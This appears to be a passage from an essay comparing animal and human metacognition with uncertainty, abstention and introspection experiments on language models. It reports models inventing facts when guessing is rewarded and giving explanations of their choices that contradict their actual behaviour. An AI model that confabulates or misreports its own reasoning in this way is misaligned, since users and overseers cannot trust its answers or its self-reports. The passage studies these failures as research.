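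Kornell and colleagues found that monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after wrong ones, and that this betting carried over from perceptual tasks to a memory task. Hampton accepts that the transfer rules out environmental cues as an explanation, and that betting after the answer rules out competition between responses. Kornell and colleagues also found that monkeys could learn to ask for hints on problems they otherwise had to solve by trial and error.

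Hampton's remaining doubt is that the monkeys may have based their bets on how long they took to answer. They took longer over answers that turned out wrong, and they bet less after slow answers. A rule such as "bet low after a slow answer" would work as well for pictures as for lines, so transfer between the tasks can't rule it out. Proust does not see this as a rival explanation, because her account relies on speed as one of its cues. She holds that slowness comes from the brain's processing and that the subject feels it, so a strict reading of the seventh condition would disqualify the mechanism she proposes.

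Cai and colleagues found that monkeys used their reaction times as a cue to confidence only when the experimenters had disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. This suggests that monkeys normally have a better cue.

Transfer doesn't rule out Perner's objection either. An animal that has learned to bet low after difficult trials can apply the rule to any task it finds difficult, just as someone who avoids hot rooms will avoid a hot train. For opt-out tasks, he adds that an animal might simply develop a tendency to press the opt-out key unless it is strongly drawn to another response. Unfamiliar stimuli don't draw it strongly to any response, so this explanation also predicts immediate transfer. It fits Kornell's bets less well, because the monkey has already answered when it bets.

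### The same odour, the same delay

One can also keep the stimulus the same and compare the subject's right answers with its wrong ones. Adam Kepecs and colleagues did this with rats. As Proust describes the experiment, a rat smelled a mixture of two odours and indicated which was stronger. Its reward came after several seconds, and before then the rat could give up and start a new trial. The researchers measured its confidence by how long it was willing to wait.

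The rats sometimes chose correctly and sometimes incorrectly when given the same mixture, and their willingness to wait differed between correct and incorrect choices. The activity of about 20 percent of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in evaluating outcomes, predicted whether the choice had been right. It followed accuracy, not the reward predicted by the rat's past experience with the stimulus. Proust concludes that learning the reward value of an external stimulus cannot explain such results.

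This conclusion is too strong if the stimulus is the odour as the rat perceives it. The learner that knows only about dots also distinguishes its right and wrong answers to the same pattern. Suppose it has to answer every time and the true density is 6. It is right when it perceives 6 or 7, and the stored values of its answer are then −1/3 and 1, which average 1/3. It is wrong when it perceives 5, and the stored value is then −1/3. A researcher who recorded the stored value would therefore find that it predicted success even for a fixed stimulus. The rat results rule out a learner that attaches values to the actual odour mixture, but not one that attaches them to a noisy perception of it.

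Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, describe a model by Kepecs and Zachary Mainen in which, as in the single-accumulator models, the strength of the evidence guides both choice and confidence. Strong evidence that the first odour dominates is still evidence about the odours. Fleming and colleagues therefore warn against inferring metarepresentation from the fact that an animal's second decision depends on its first. They treat whether the second decision involves metarepresentation as an empirical question whose answer may vary from case to case.

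Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider (2016) ran a comparable experiment on infants of 12 and 18 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two opaque boxes, a curtain covered the boxes for a varying time, and the infant then pointed to a box and searched it. The toy was out of reach in a pocket inside the box, so the experimenters could measure how long each infant kept searching. According to Proust, this persistence should vary with the delay alone if it reflects only the strength of the memory. If it reflects confidence in the choice, it should also vary with whether the infant pointed to the right box, as long as the delay is short enough for the infant to remember anything. The results fitted the second prediction.

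But memories can differ in strength after the same delay. An infant who watched the hiding closely will have a stronger memory than one who was looking at the experimenter's face. The first infant will be more likely to point correctly and to keep searching. Persistence would then vary with accuracy as well as delay, even if infants didn't evaluate their memories. The experiment rules out delay as the cue, much as the rat experiment rules out the mixture.

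### Holding the input fixed

These experiments yield a general test, which is to hold the input fixed, vary the subject's internal state, and check whether the signal changes. If it does, the subject is using information that is not in the input; otherwise, the signal depends on the input alone.

In the rat and infant studies, the subjects' internal states vary by chance, but an experimenter can also change them. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes a study by David Washburn and colleagues in which magnetic stimulation disrupted a monkey's memory. The monkey still used the opt-out response appropriately, although it could not have learned from the screen which memories the stimulation had damaged. The study used only one monkey, but it is the most direct evidence that opting out can depend on the subject's own state.

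When other researchers disrupted the upper side of monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the animals' confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy, but the accuracy itself stayed the same. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports that four monkeys' willingness to wait for a reward gave a meta-d′/d′ reliably above zero in both a perceptual task and a memory task, so there was a signal to disrupt. The simplest models, in which one quantity produces both choice and confidence, have difficulty explaining this separation. Fleming and colleagues infer from similar findings in people that at least some separate representation must guide the second-order decision, though they add that it need not be a metarepresentation. It could still represent how hard the trial is.

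Monkeys' confidence can also be systematically wrong. When Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues showed them pictures in high or low contrast, the contrast changed how much the monkeys bet on their answers but not how often they were right. Proust can take this as the fluency effect she would expect, while Perner can say that the low-contrast pictures merely looked harder.

Even a perfect result on the fixed-input test would leave Perner's question open. The test identifies where a signal gets its information, but a signal can get its information from the subject and still represent the task. In Perner's example, someone develops a fever in a room kept at 20 degrees. She may shiver and complain that the room is cold. Her feeling changed with her internal state, but it is still a feeling about the room, and is now mistaken.

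To find out what the signal represents, an experimenter would have to look at what the subject does with it next. Suppose magnetic stimulation makes a monkey forget one picture, and the monkey declines the test. If it treats the problem as one with the picture, it should still be wary of that picture the next day, but treat other pictures as usual in the meantime. If it treats the problem as one with itself, it should be wary of every picture until the stimulation wears off, then treat them all normally, including the one it forgot. The experiment would need a sham stimulation that feels the same, since otherwise the monkey could learn to decline whenever it felt the pulse. The procedure is easier to carry out on a neural network, because a researcher can repeat the input exactly while changing the activations.

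## Language models that abstain or pass a question on

The fixed-input test is much easier to run on language models than on monkeys, so models that abstain are well suited to finding out whether the signal behind a declined question depends on the question or on the state of the system answering it.

### How a model comes to abstain

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, does little to teach it to abstain. After "The capital of Australia is", the text nearly always continues with the name of a city, so the model learns to name a city whether or not it has learned which one is right. Scoring can make this worse. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", the opt-out formula puts the threshold for answering at (0 + 0)/(1 + 0) = 0. A guess then never scores lower than abstaining, and developers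 who choose between models by such tests will favour the ones that guess. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) attributes models' invention of facts partly to training and evaluation of this kind.

Developers try to correct this after pretraining. For example, they can collect questions that a model usually gets wrong and train it to reply "I don't know" to them. The model could learn which kinds of question call for that reply, or it could learn to give it when its activations are in a state that tends to precede errors.

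Such a state has to exist before training can connect it to anything, and pretraining seems to produce one. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports directions in pretrained models that predict whether an answer will be correct, usually most accurately in the middle layers. Larger models were not consistently better than small ones. Instruction tuning and tuning a model to express "I don't know" both strengthened the signal. Abstention training may therefore work largely by sharpening an existing signal and teaching the model to express it.

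### A familiar name

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one signal controls refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they raise or lower one another's activity. One group of features, active by default, makes the model state that it has too little information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a feature for known entities, which suppresses the default group, so the model answers. When the question is about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the default group and the model declines.

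The researchers then asked the same question about Batkin while activating the "known answer" features or inhibiting the ones for unknown names, and the model claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports similar results from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at any moment. Some of these directions varied with whether the model recognised an athlete or a film. The paper reports that steering along them made the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

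The same failure happens without any intervention when the model recognises a name but cannot recall the relevant facts. Recognising the name suppresses the refusal, and the model makes up something plausible. In one case that Anthropic's researchers traced, the model apparently recognised an author's name and so named the wrong paper.

People can make a similar mistake when a famous politician's name is so familiar that they feel sure they can say what the politician studied, but can't recall it. On Proust's account, the failing search then weakens their feeling of knowing. In the misfiring circuit, failing to recall anything doesn't restore the refusal. Proust could accept the known-entity feature as a cue if it reflected how easily the network processes the name. If it works more like a list of famous people, she would call it stimulus learning.

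For Carruthers, "this person is well known" is a thought about the person. Whether the feature has that content depends on what it is for. When the model recognises an author whose work it can't recall, the feature is accurate if it means that the name is well known, and the fault lies in the refusal circuit that relies on it. If the feature instead means that the network can retrieve facts about the person, it misrepresents the network. *Do I Know This Entity?* leans towards this second reading, suggesting that models may have internal representations of their own capabilities. Shea's test would count the feature as metarepresentation on the second reading and as an ordinary representation of the world on the first.

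Researchers could help to choose between them by editing the network so that it lost its facts about Michael Jordan but still recognised the name. If the model then refused to answer questions about him, the gate would depend on recall. If it invented a career for him, the gate would depend on recognising the name. The natural misfires suggest the second result.

### Delegating to a teammate

When a model knows a question's subject well but not its answer, familiarity is of little use for judging whether it can answer. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models can act on uncertainty about the answer itself. He adapted the opt-out task rather than rely on what models write about their own states, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about introspection and can imitate it.

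In his Delegate Game, a model answers each question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the team's correct answers. The model first sees 50 earlier questions with feedback on how the teammate did. Suppose the model can answer 50 of 100 new questions, and the teammate answers 60% correctly whichever questions it is given. Delegating everything would yield 60 correct answers. Keeping exactly the questions the model could answer would yield about 80, made up of its own 50 and about 30 from the teammate. Delegating half the questions at random would yield only 55.

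Ackerman tested 17 models from six developers, released between early 2024 and August 2025. He used 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 questions about obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Each model first answered the questions without a teammate, which showed the ones that were hard for it. The models averaged 48 percent on the multiple-choice versions.

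A model might delegate a question because it *looks* hard, so Ackerman removed the influence of the question's subject, answer type, difficulty as rated by people, length, and share of characters that were not letters. For models whose token probabilities he could obtain, he also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would answer correctly, and removed the influence of that estimate. The result is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together after allowing for other factors. A value of 0 means no remaining relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

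Even after these controls, many models delegated more often on questions they had got wrong, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. More recent models generally did better, so the newest may already exceed 0.3.

A low correlation with being right could mean that a model doesn't use its uncertainty, or that its uncertainty is a poor guide to error. Ackerman tested this with entropy, a measure of how widely a model's probability is spread over the options. With four options, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one option has all the probability, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. On the multiple-choice sets, most models with available token probabilities delegated more when their entropy in the first test had been high, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best case. But a model's top probability was higher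 for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only 50 to 75 percent of the time, where 50 is chance, so part of the low correlation comes from uncertainty being a poor guide to error.

The model cannot use these probabilities to make its decision, because the network computes them last, from its final layer. If the probabilities from one run predict the decision in another, something earlier in the network probably varies with them and influences the decision. Ackerman calls this an upstream correlate and says only an analysis of the activations could identify it.

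Competition between responses is a simpler explanation, as it was for the dolphin. When the option to delegate is offered alongside the possible answers, a model might choose it merely because it gives none of them much probability. Ackerman therefore had some of the more successful models choose only whether to answer or delegate, then showed them the question again if they chose to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

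The models still played badly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than its stronger member would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate, some models rarely deferred even to a teammate with a perfect record, and Grok 3 delegated too much. Several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Surface cues often predicted whether a model would delegate at least as well as its own uncertainty did.

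Models' explanations of their choices were even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed 11 right answers out of 50 in one explanation and 32 in another, and its choice sometimes contradicted the reasoning it had just written. These explanations therefore do not describe well the process that led to delegation.

The entropy result fits Proust's account because it ties delegation to one of her cues, the balance between candidate answers, after Ackerman had removed the effect of the question's appearance. She would attribute the influence of surface cues to stimulus learning. Carruthers can treat the model's uncertainty as he treats a monkey's, and Langland-Hassan can treat delegating as the first-order step that comes before any thought of being unsure. All three accounts can therefore accept the correlations, but they differ over what a change in the internal signal would do.

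### A second chance at the same question

Ackerman's Second Chance Game is a harder test. The experimenter shows the model a question from the first test, says that its earlier answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without revealing the earlier answer. A person retaking an exam this way could notice which answer comes to mind and avoid it.

Models sometimes change an answer for no good reason, so Ackerman ran a second version in which the prompt said the response had been lost in transmission. If a model changes 10 percent of its answers after this neutral prompt and 46 percent after the original prompt, its normalised score is (46 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 0.4. A model that always avoided its first answer would score 1. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

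He also checked whether other strategies could explain the high scores. A model that picked at random would do no better than chance on questions it had first got wrong, but the successful models did. A model that picked implausible options would not favour the option it had ranked second, and one that added noise to its choice would spread its probability more widely than before. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had scores on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain.

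This result is harder to interpret because, in every case, a model was more likely to change its answer when it had been unsure at first. A person would find it easiest to avoid an answer she was sure she had given. The pattern suggests that the instruction works partly by suppressing whichever option is leading, which is most likely to change the answer when the lead is small. Carruthers would call that executive control, since inhibiting an answer does not require representing it as one's own. If models had avoided their most confident answers most reliably, it would be much more plausible that they were predicting their own responses.

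### Changing the uncertainty and keeping the question

A researcher has to change the upstream signal to find out whether it drives the decision. A 2026 paper, *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, does this in a model that Meta released with open weights. The researchers gave the model factual multiple-choice questions and searched its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. They looked for directions along which activity varied with how uncertain the model's scores for the options were.

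The directions generalized to other question sets and tasks. The researchers found them while the model was simply answering, but the directions were also related to the confidence it stated and whether it delegated. Steering along them changed how readily the model delegated.

The researchers also tried ablation, which removes a direction from the activations. In the earlier example, activations *h* = (1, 2) and a direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8) gave a reading of 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 times *v* from *h* leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which gives a reading of 0. If delegation depended on this direction alone, removing it should stop the model from delegating according to its uncertainty. Ablation had weaker and more selective effects than steering. The directions are enough to influence delegation, but the model apparently has other ways to reach the same decision.

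The model passes the fixed-input test here, because its internal state and decision change while the question stays the same. A sceptic can object that the directions also promote words about abstaining, so steering might produce the abstention directly, without acting through the model's uncertainty. But the researchers derived the directions from uncertainty between answers, not from examples of declining, so the network already had the link to abstaining.

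This result seems to fit Proust's view better than any other result on networks so far. The signal is part of the process of choosing an answer, affects the decision, and works in several tasks, as the monkeys' betting did. It would count against her view if the directions turned out to follow the obscurity of the topic, which researchers could check by comparing equally obscure questions that are easy and hard for the model. The result doesn't yet count against Carruthers, since his account already lets uncertainty cause a choice. Shea would need to know whether the network uses the direction to keep track of how reliable its answers are, or whether the direction only correlates with their reliability.

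A researcher could extend the Delegate Game to test whether the uncertainty signal reflects how hard a question is for anyone or only for this network. While steering the uncertainty upwards, the researcher would ask the model how likely its *teammate* is to get the question right. If the signal means that the question is hard for anyone, that estimate should fall along with the model's estimate for itself. If only the model's estimate for itself falls, the signal concerns difficulty specific to this network. Perner could still describe that as the question being hard for this network, but it would not be the general kind of difficulty that an onlooker could judge.

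*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* examines how training strengthens such links in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Before fine-tuning, the model's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty between answers better than chance. The researchers then trained it on the Delegate Game using only the labels "answer" and "delegate", and its stated confidence improved too. When they intervened on the relevant directions, the confidence reports changed while the accuracy of the answers stayed largely the same. This suggests that confidence reports depend partly on a separate mechanism, though a single small model is weak evidence for a general claim. Monkeys showed a similar separation when researchers disrupted their prefrontal cortex.

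### The input or the activations

The fixed-input test shows where a signal comes from, but Perner objects that this doesn't settle what the signal is about. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tests a version of this question on language models. It starts from an experiment in which Jack Lindsey at Anthropic told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into them. On some trials he added the direction for a concept, such as dogs, to the models' activations. The models sometimes reported the injection and rarely reported one that had not happened.

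In Lindsey's design, the text is the same whether or not he injects anything into the model's activations. Someone who saw only the text could do no better than chance, so a model that succeeds must be using its activations. But the injection also makes the trial unusual, and the model might be responding to that. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and added sentences to the prompt claiming that the model was obsessed with a concept.

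The researchers first offered models two answers, that someone had injected a thought or that nobody had. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B performed much like the Claude models, but they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. Qwen-2.5-72B hardly ever reported an injected thought. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance and favoured the injected-thought answer. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen did so even more often. None of the three models could reliably tell a change in the input from a change in the activations.

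The two-way result still shows that activations affect the report, but the three-way failure shows that the report does not identify the source, just as the feverish person's complaint about a cold room does not.

The test is also hard to carry out. In Llama, detection worked best when the researchers injected the concept at layer 2 of 80. Activations there are still close to the input text, so the injection may have been much like a change of prompt. Singh and colleagues note that some prompt will probably produce much the same activations as any given injection. They also couldn't test the Claude models on which Lindsey's claim rests.

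Singh and colleagues' other experiments use a task modelled on biofeedback, in which patients watch a readout of their own heart rate. The model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations along some direction, and has to predict the label for a new sentence. Models can do this, but the direction often tracks something in the text, such as whether the sentence describes a wrong act. When the researchers used a direction derived from shuffled labels, which no longer tracks the meaning, accuracy fell close to that of always giving the most common label. In a related task, Gemma predicted whether its stored knowledge would override a contradicting claim in the prompt. It was right 48 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a simple classifier that saw only the input representations of the names involved.

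These results count against treating a network's success at predicting its own activations as proof of monitoring. When a model abstains, as with the familiar name, what looks like a signal about the network may be information already in the question.

Singh and colleagues go further and argue that behaviour alone can never establish introspection in the strong sense, because every answer a language model gives is a readout of its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive also reads its activations, but nobody says that it is introspecting. They ask instead for evidence of a second-order process, one that takes another of the system's computations as its input. Disrupting such a process should impair the model's judgments about its answers but leave the answers intact, which is roughly what the interventions on Llama-3.1-8B did.

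This standard is stricter than some accounts in the dispute require. It describes the inner monitoring that Carruthers denies even to people, who he thinks know their own minds by interpretation. On his account, then, failing to meet it would not set a model apart from a person. Singh and colleagues consider such inferential self-knowledge comparatively easy to achieve. Proust requires one subsystem to evaluate another, but not to recognise where a disturbance came from. The three-way test would matter most to Shea and the later Carruthers, who accept nonconceptual representations of one's own processing. If a model passed it with injections in the middle layers and new concepts, they would have a signal that separates the network's state from the text.

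### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training can give a signal the function of assessing the network, a function the signals in the earlier experiments may lack. Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. They added a probe at the end of each network and adjusted the network with a small set of extra weights. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held back whole topics for testing.

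Accuracy here is the probability a model gives to the correct option, and consistency is how far its probability is concentrated on any one option. Consistency is 1 − *H*/log *M*, where *H* is the entropy and *M* the number of options. If the question is which of four cities is the capital of Australia, a model that gives all its probability to Sydney has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

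| How the model divides its probability | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on Canberra, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 on each city | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.97 on Sydney, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The researchers rewarded the models only for predicting their accuracy. The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but they followed consistency on more distant ones. One model's predictions about new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It strongly overestimated itself on many questions that it reliably got wrong, as in the table's last row. On new kinds of arithmetic, which were much like the kinds in its training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency.

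Models trained on arithmetic tracked their accuracy on arithmetic but their consistency on medicine and science. When the probe was moved to the middle of the network, the models still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. Yax and colleagues describe tracking consistency as first-person metacognition, since the model uses a property of its own processing. They compare tracking accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching which topics the model does well on.

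This distinction is nearly the same as Proust's distinction between learning from one's own activity and learning about stimuli. On her view, the less accurate signal is the metacognitive one. As she would expect of a cue, it can't reveal an error that comes easily, such as the confident "Sydney" in the table. Yax and colleagues cite evidence that human confidence in perceptual judgments also follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

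The probe's training supports Shea's view better. The probe was trained to predict the accuracy of one network, and its targets would differ for another network trained on the same questions. If training gives a signal its function, the probe's output represents how likely this network's answer is to be correct. A high output is then false when the network is reliably wrong. That meets Shea's test for metarepresentation without requiring concepts. Carruthers could reply that the output only estimates how hard a question is, but the estimate is for one network, so "hard" would have to mean hard for that network.

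The experiment does not test metacognitive control, because the prediction never decides whether the model answers. The extra weights only make predictions, and the network cannot answer questions while they are in place. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but the first figure comes from the models' written estimates and the second from the probe, so the increase does not show how much the models improved at using information they already had.

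Other training methods are designed more directly for practical use. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) includes a task in which a model picks which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly, much as Nelson's students ranked the questions they had missed. A developer could use these choices to decide which question to send to a larger model. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses the accuracy of a model's judgments about its own performance as a training signal.

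To persuade Carruthers, researchers would need to train a single network to estimate its own accuracy while still answering questions, and to abstain when the estimate was low. They would then lower the estimate on a question that the network answers well and leave the rest of its processing alone. If the network abstained, it would be acting on a false representation of its own state.

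## Which self-regulating processes should count?

When a person stands on one leg, her brain predicts where each small sway will take her, and her muscles correct it before she notices. If metacognition only requires a system to monitor and control its own processing by learned cues, this seems to qualify. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists this among the objections to procedural metacognition and credits it to Nagel. Her paper uses a different example, the nervous system's shift from sight to touch as darkness falls, and she thinks Proust's definition can exclude that shift.

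### Skipping rope

The difficulty goes back to the idea of a feedback loop. In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described behaviour as a series of "test-operate-test-exit" units. In each unit, the system compares its present state with a goal state, acts on the difference, and repeats this until the two match. Nelson and Narens later described metacognition with loops of this kind, but the same loops also describe ordinary actions such as filling a glass.

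Langland-Hassan objects to the view that a creature is metacognitive whenever it represents its own states without concepts. He thinks this would make almost all movement and perception metacognitive, and we would lose sight of what we wanted to understand, an organism's awareness of its own mind. His examples are skipping rope and swatting flies. When someone skips rope, the brain sends a command to jump, predicts what the feet and eyes will sense, and compares the prediction with what they do sense. If the rope arrives 0.05 seconds sooner than expected, the next jump comes earlier. One process has predicted, checked and corrected another. Langland-Hassan also calls the question delicate and says he hasn't settled it. Proust asks for even less than representation, so she needs to answer the objection too.

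### Is the goal information?

Her main answer is that metacognition depends on what a loop is for, not on how it is built. In the discussion under *How does metacognition work?*, the novelist Scott Bakker asked her whether squinting is metacognitive. Proust said that it is, and then asked why the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light isn't. Her answer was that people squint to get more precise information, whereas the reflex protects the eye. Balance and skipping fail in the same way, since one keeps the body upright and the other keeps the feet clear of the rope. (The pupil is an awkward example, because it also narrows when you look at something close, which sharpens the image.)

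This reply has to count the monkey in the opt-out task as metacognitive, even though the monkey is working for food. Proust can say that the monkey has an informational goal along the way, because it needs a correct judgment to get the food. But a girl skipping also needs to see the rope to clear it. The two cases differ in the quantity each loop checks. On Proust's account, the monkey gives up on its judgment when a signal indicates that the judgment is unlikely to be right, whereas the girl jumps sooner when a signal indicates that the timing of her feet is off. If she stopped at dusk because she could no longer see the rope well enough, she would be responding to the same kind of signal as the monkey.

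Nagel's example is harder to exclude. Suppose sight places a cup 10 centimetres from the edge of a table and touch places it at 12. The best estimate weights each sense by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. In daylight, with a variance of 1 for sight and 4 for touch, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate is 10.4. At dusk the variance for sight might rise to 16, which swaps the weights and moves the estimate to 11.6. People come very close to this ideal. The process exists to produce accurate information and adjusts to the quality of its inputs, so it passes the informational test.

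Proust's demand for a separate evaluator excludes the process that combines vision with other senses. Some researchers had suggested that the nervous system stores an estimate of error with every measurement, which a separate process could then use. Nagel favours a later account by Wei Ji Ma and colleagues that needs no such separate process. When vision is blurred, a wider spread of neurons fires, and the spread itself weakens the influence of vision on the combined estimate. Nagel argues that in genuine metacognition, information about one subsystem becomes an input to another.

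Together, the two conditions work fairly well, since they exclude balance, skipping and the weighting of the senses but include opting out and the feeling of knowing. Eye movements are a harder test. When you look across a room at a clock, your eyes often land slightly short, and a second small movement corrects them without your noticing. The goal is to see, and a separate process does the checking. Proust can reply that this process checks where the eyes point, not how good the view is.

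### Levels of control

The encyclopedia also replies that posture and body temperature are under *subpersonal* control, meaning that parts of the body handle them whatever the person is doing, whereas metacognition concerns things the person does, such as categorising, remembering and solving problems. Metacognition is also narrower than cognitive control. In the Stroop test, someone sees the word "RED" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. Cognitive control keeps her from reading out the word. Metacognition would let her sense whether she had probably got it right and whether another second's thought was worthwhile.

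On its own, the appeal to levels draws the line in the wrong place. A gymnast on a beam controls her balance deliberately, as a person, but she isn't evaluating her own thinking. Accepting only control by the whole person would also exclude much of the unconscious control that Proust wants to count as metacognition. She accepts that people correct their cognitive actions unconsciously, much as an expert typist corrects a slip, and she quotes the neuroscientist Chris Frith's remark that explicit metacognition is "the tip of an iceberg".

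### Conscious feelings

The remaining reply is that metacognition works through conscious feelings. In *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, Proust describes a feeling as a reactive, subjective experience with a distinctive embodied quality. Nagel agrees that consciousness makes human metacognitive feelings special. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue is aware that she is searching for it, and can therefore choose whether to carry on. At dusk, by contrast, she may feel that seeing has become difficult, but this feeling doesn't cause her to shift from sight to touch, because the blurred signal causes both the feeling and the shift.

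The appeal to feelings excludes the weighting of the senses but not balance. Someone who steps onto ice feels herself slip and shortens her stride. Proust would call this a bodily or agentive feeling rather than a metacognitive one, but these kinds of feeling seem to differ in what they are for, so Proust is again relying on informational goals.

A feeling of ease also has no fixed meaning. It normally makes trivia statements seem truer, but after Christian Unkelbach trained people with feedback in which the high-contrast statements were false, they judged easily processed statements as less true. The reversal persisted when every statement appeared in black on white and some were easier to process only because they had flashed up earlier. Nagel concludes that people learn to associate fluency with truth as a cat learns to associate the sound of a can opener with food. She also thinks that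 fluency may guide people's thinking only when they take it to be about one of their own mental states, as when they interpret an easy statement as something they remember. If she is right, the feelings that Proust relies on guide people only when they attribute mental states to themselves.

The appeal to feelings may also exclude the animals. Nate Kornell, whose macaques transferred their betting to a new task, asked in 2014 whether animals monitor their certainty and answered "Probably not." He thinks their performance can be explained without conscious feelings, and he doubts that a judgment based on an internal cognitive cue is any more impressive than one based on hunger. Nagel adds that animals have few ways of thinking harder about a problem, so how a conscious feeling of doubt would help them is unclear. Proust finds it more plausible that the animals feel something, but her best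 evidence for procedural metacognition then depends on a claim about animal experience that the opt-out task doesn't test.

### A network that stops when it is sure enough

Engineers sometimes save computing time by letting a neural network stop before its last layer. For example, a network might sort photographs into cats, dogs and foxes using 12 blocks of layers. After each block, a small readout turns the activations into a probability for each animal, and a rule stops the network as soon as the highest probability passes 0.9.

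For a clear photograph of a cat, the highest probability might be 0.62 after the first block and 0.94 after the second, so the network stops there. For a fox half hidden by a hedge, it might be 0.41, 0.52, 0.66, 0.79, 0.87 and then 0.92, so the network stops after six blocks. If the probability never passes 0.9, the network runs all 12 blocks and outputs the most probable label. This is the simplest form of a test-operate-test-exit unit.

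The 0.9 rule serves to get information as well as to save computing, because it runs more blocks when the answer is in doubt. A timer that stopped processing every photograph after four blocks would use the same total of eight blocks on these two photographs, but it would process the cat for two blocks longer than necessary and stop on the fox while the highest probability was still 0.79. The rule therefore fits the encyclopedia's description of metacognition as making the best of one's informational goals given limited time and resources.

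The rule also meets the requirement of a separate evaluator, though barely. It takes a number that the blocks produce while classifying and uses it to determine whether processing continues, which the blocks themselves don't do. It may be too simple to call a subsystem. The rule also doesn't learn. If only 80 percent of the answers given at 0.9 were right, the network would still stop at 0.9, whereas Proust expects a subject to revise its standards. An engineer could fix this by making the threshold rise after a run of errors, as the second accumulator does in Proust's model.

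Carruthers would not count the network, because the 0.92 represents how likely it is that the photograph shows a fox. The network probably fails Shea's test too. A prediction error instructs the system to change what a stored expectation represents, but the command to stop is satisfied when the computing stops, regardless of what the network's representations represent. The network could qualify as metacognitive only on a view like Proust's.

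Many neural networks have *normalisation layers*, which rescale activations to keep them within a workable range. One common kind subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The layer measures and adjusts the network's own activity, but it does so in the same way however doubtful the answer is, and nothing else uses the measurements. It resembles the weighting of the senses but is less connected to the quality of the information. A thermostat is a weaker candidate still, because it monitors and controls the temperature of a room rather than its own activity.

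| Process | Regulates its own processing | Aims at good information | Separate part evaluates the processing | Control by the whole agent | Works through conscious feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping one's balance | Yes | No | Yes, but for posture | Usually not | Sometimes |
| Weighting sight and touch | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Macaque declining a hard trial | Yes, according to Proust | Yes, on the way to food | Yes, according to Proust | Yes | Disputed |
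| Network that stops at 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes, barely | Only if the network is an agent | Only if the network is conscious |
| Normalisation layer | Yes | Only indirectly | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |

### Introspection made light

Philosophers and computer scientists have had a similar dispute about introspection in language models. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They deliberately do not require consciousness, or direct or privileged access to one's own mind.

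The definition excludes mere imitation. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote it, the account included reading the poem aloud several times. The model most plausibly produced this detail because people write such things about their poems.

They think another example qualifies. The software that picks a model's next token divides each token's score *z* by a setting called the *sampling temperature*, *T*, before computing the probabilities, so token *i* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and 0.66 at 1.5. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable, so the text gets stranger. The model has no direct access to the setting, and its developers don't train it to detect the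 temperature.

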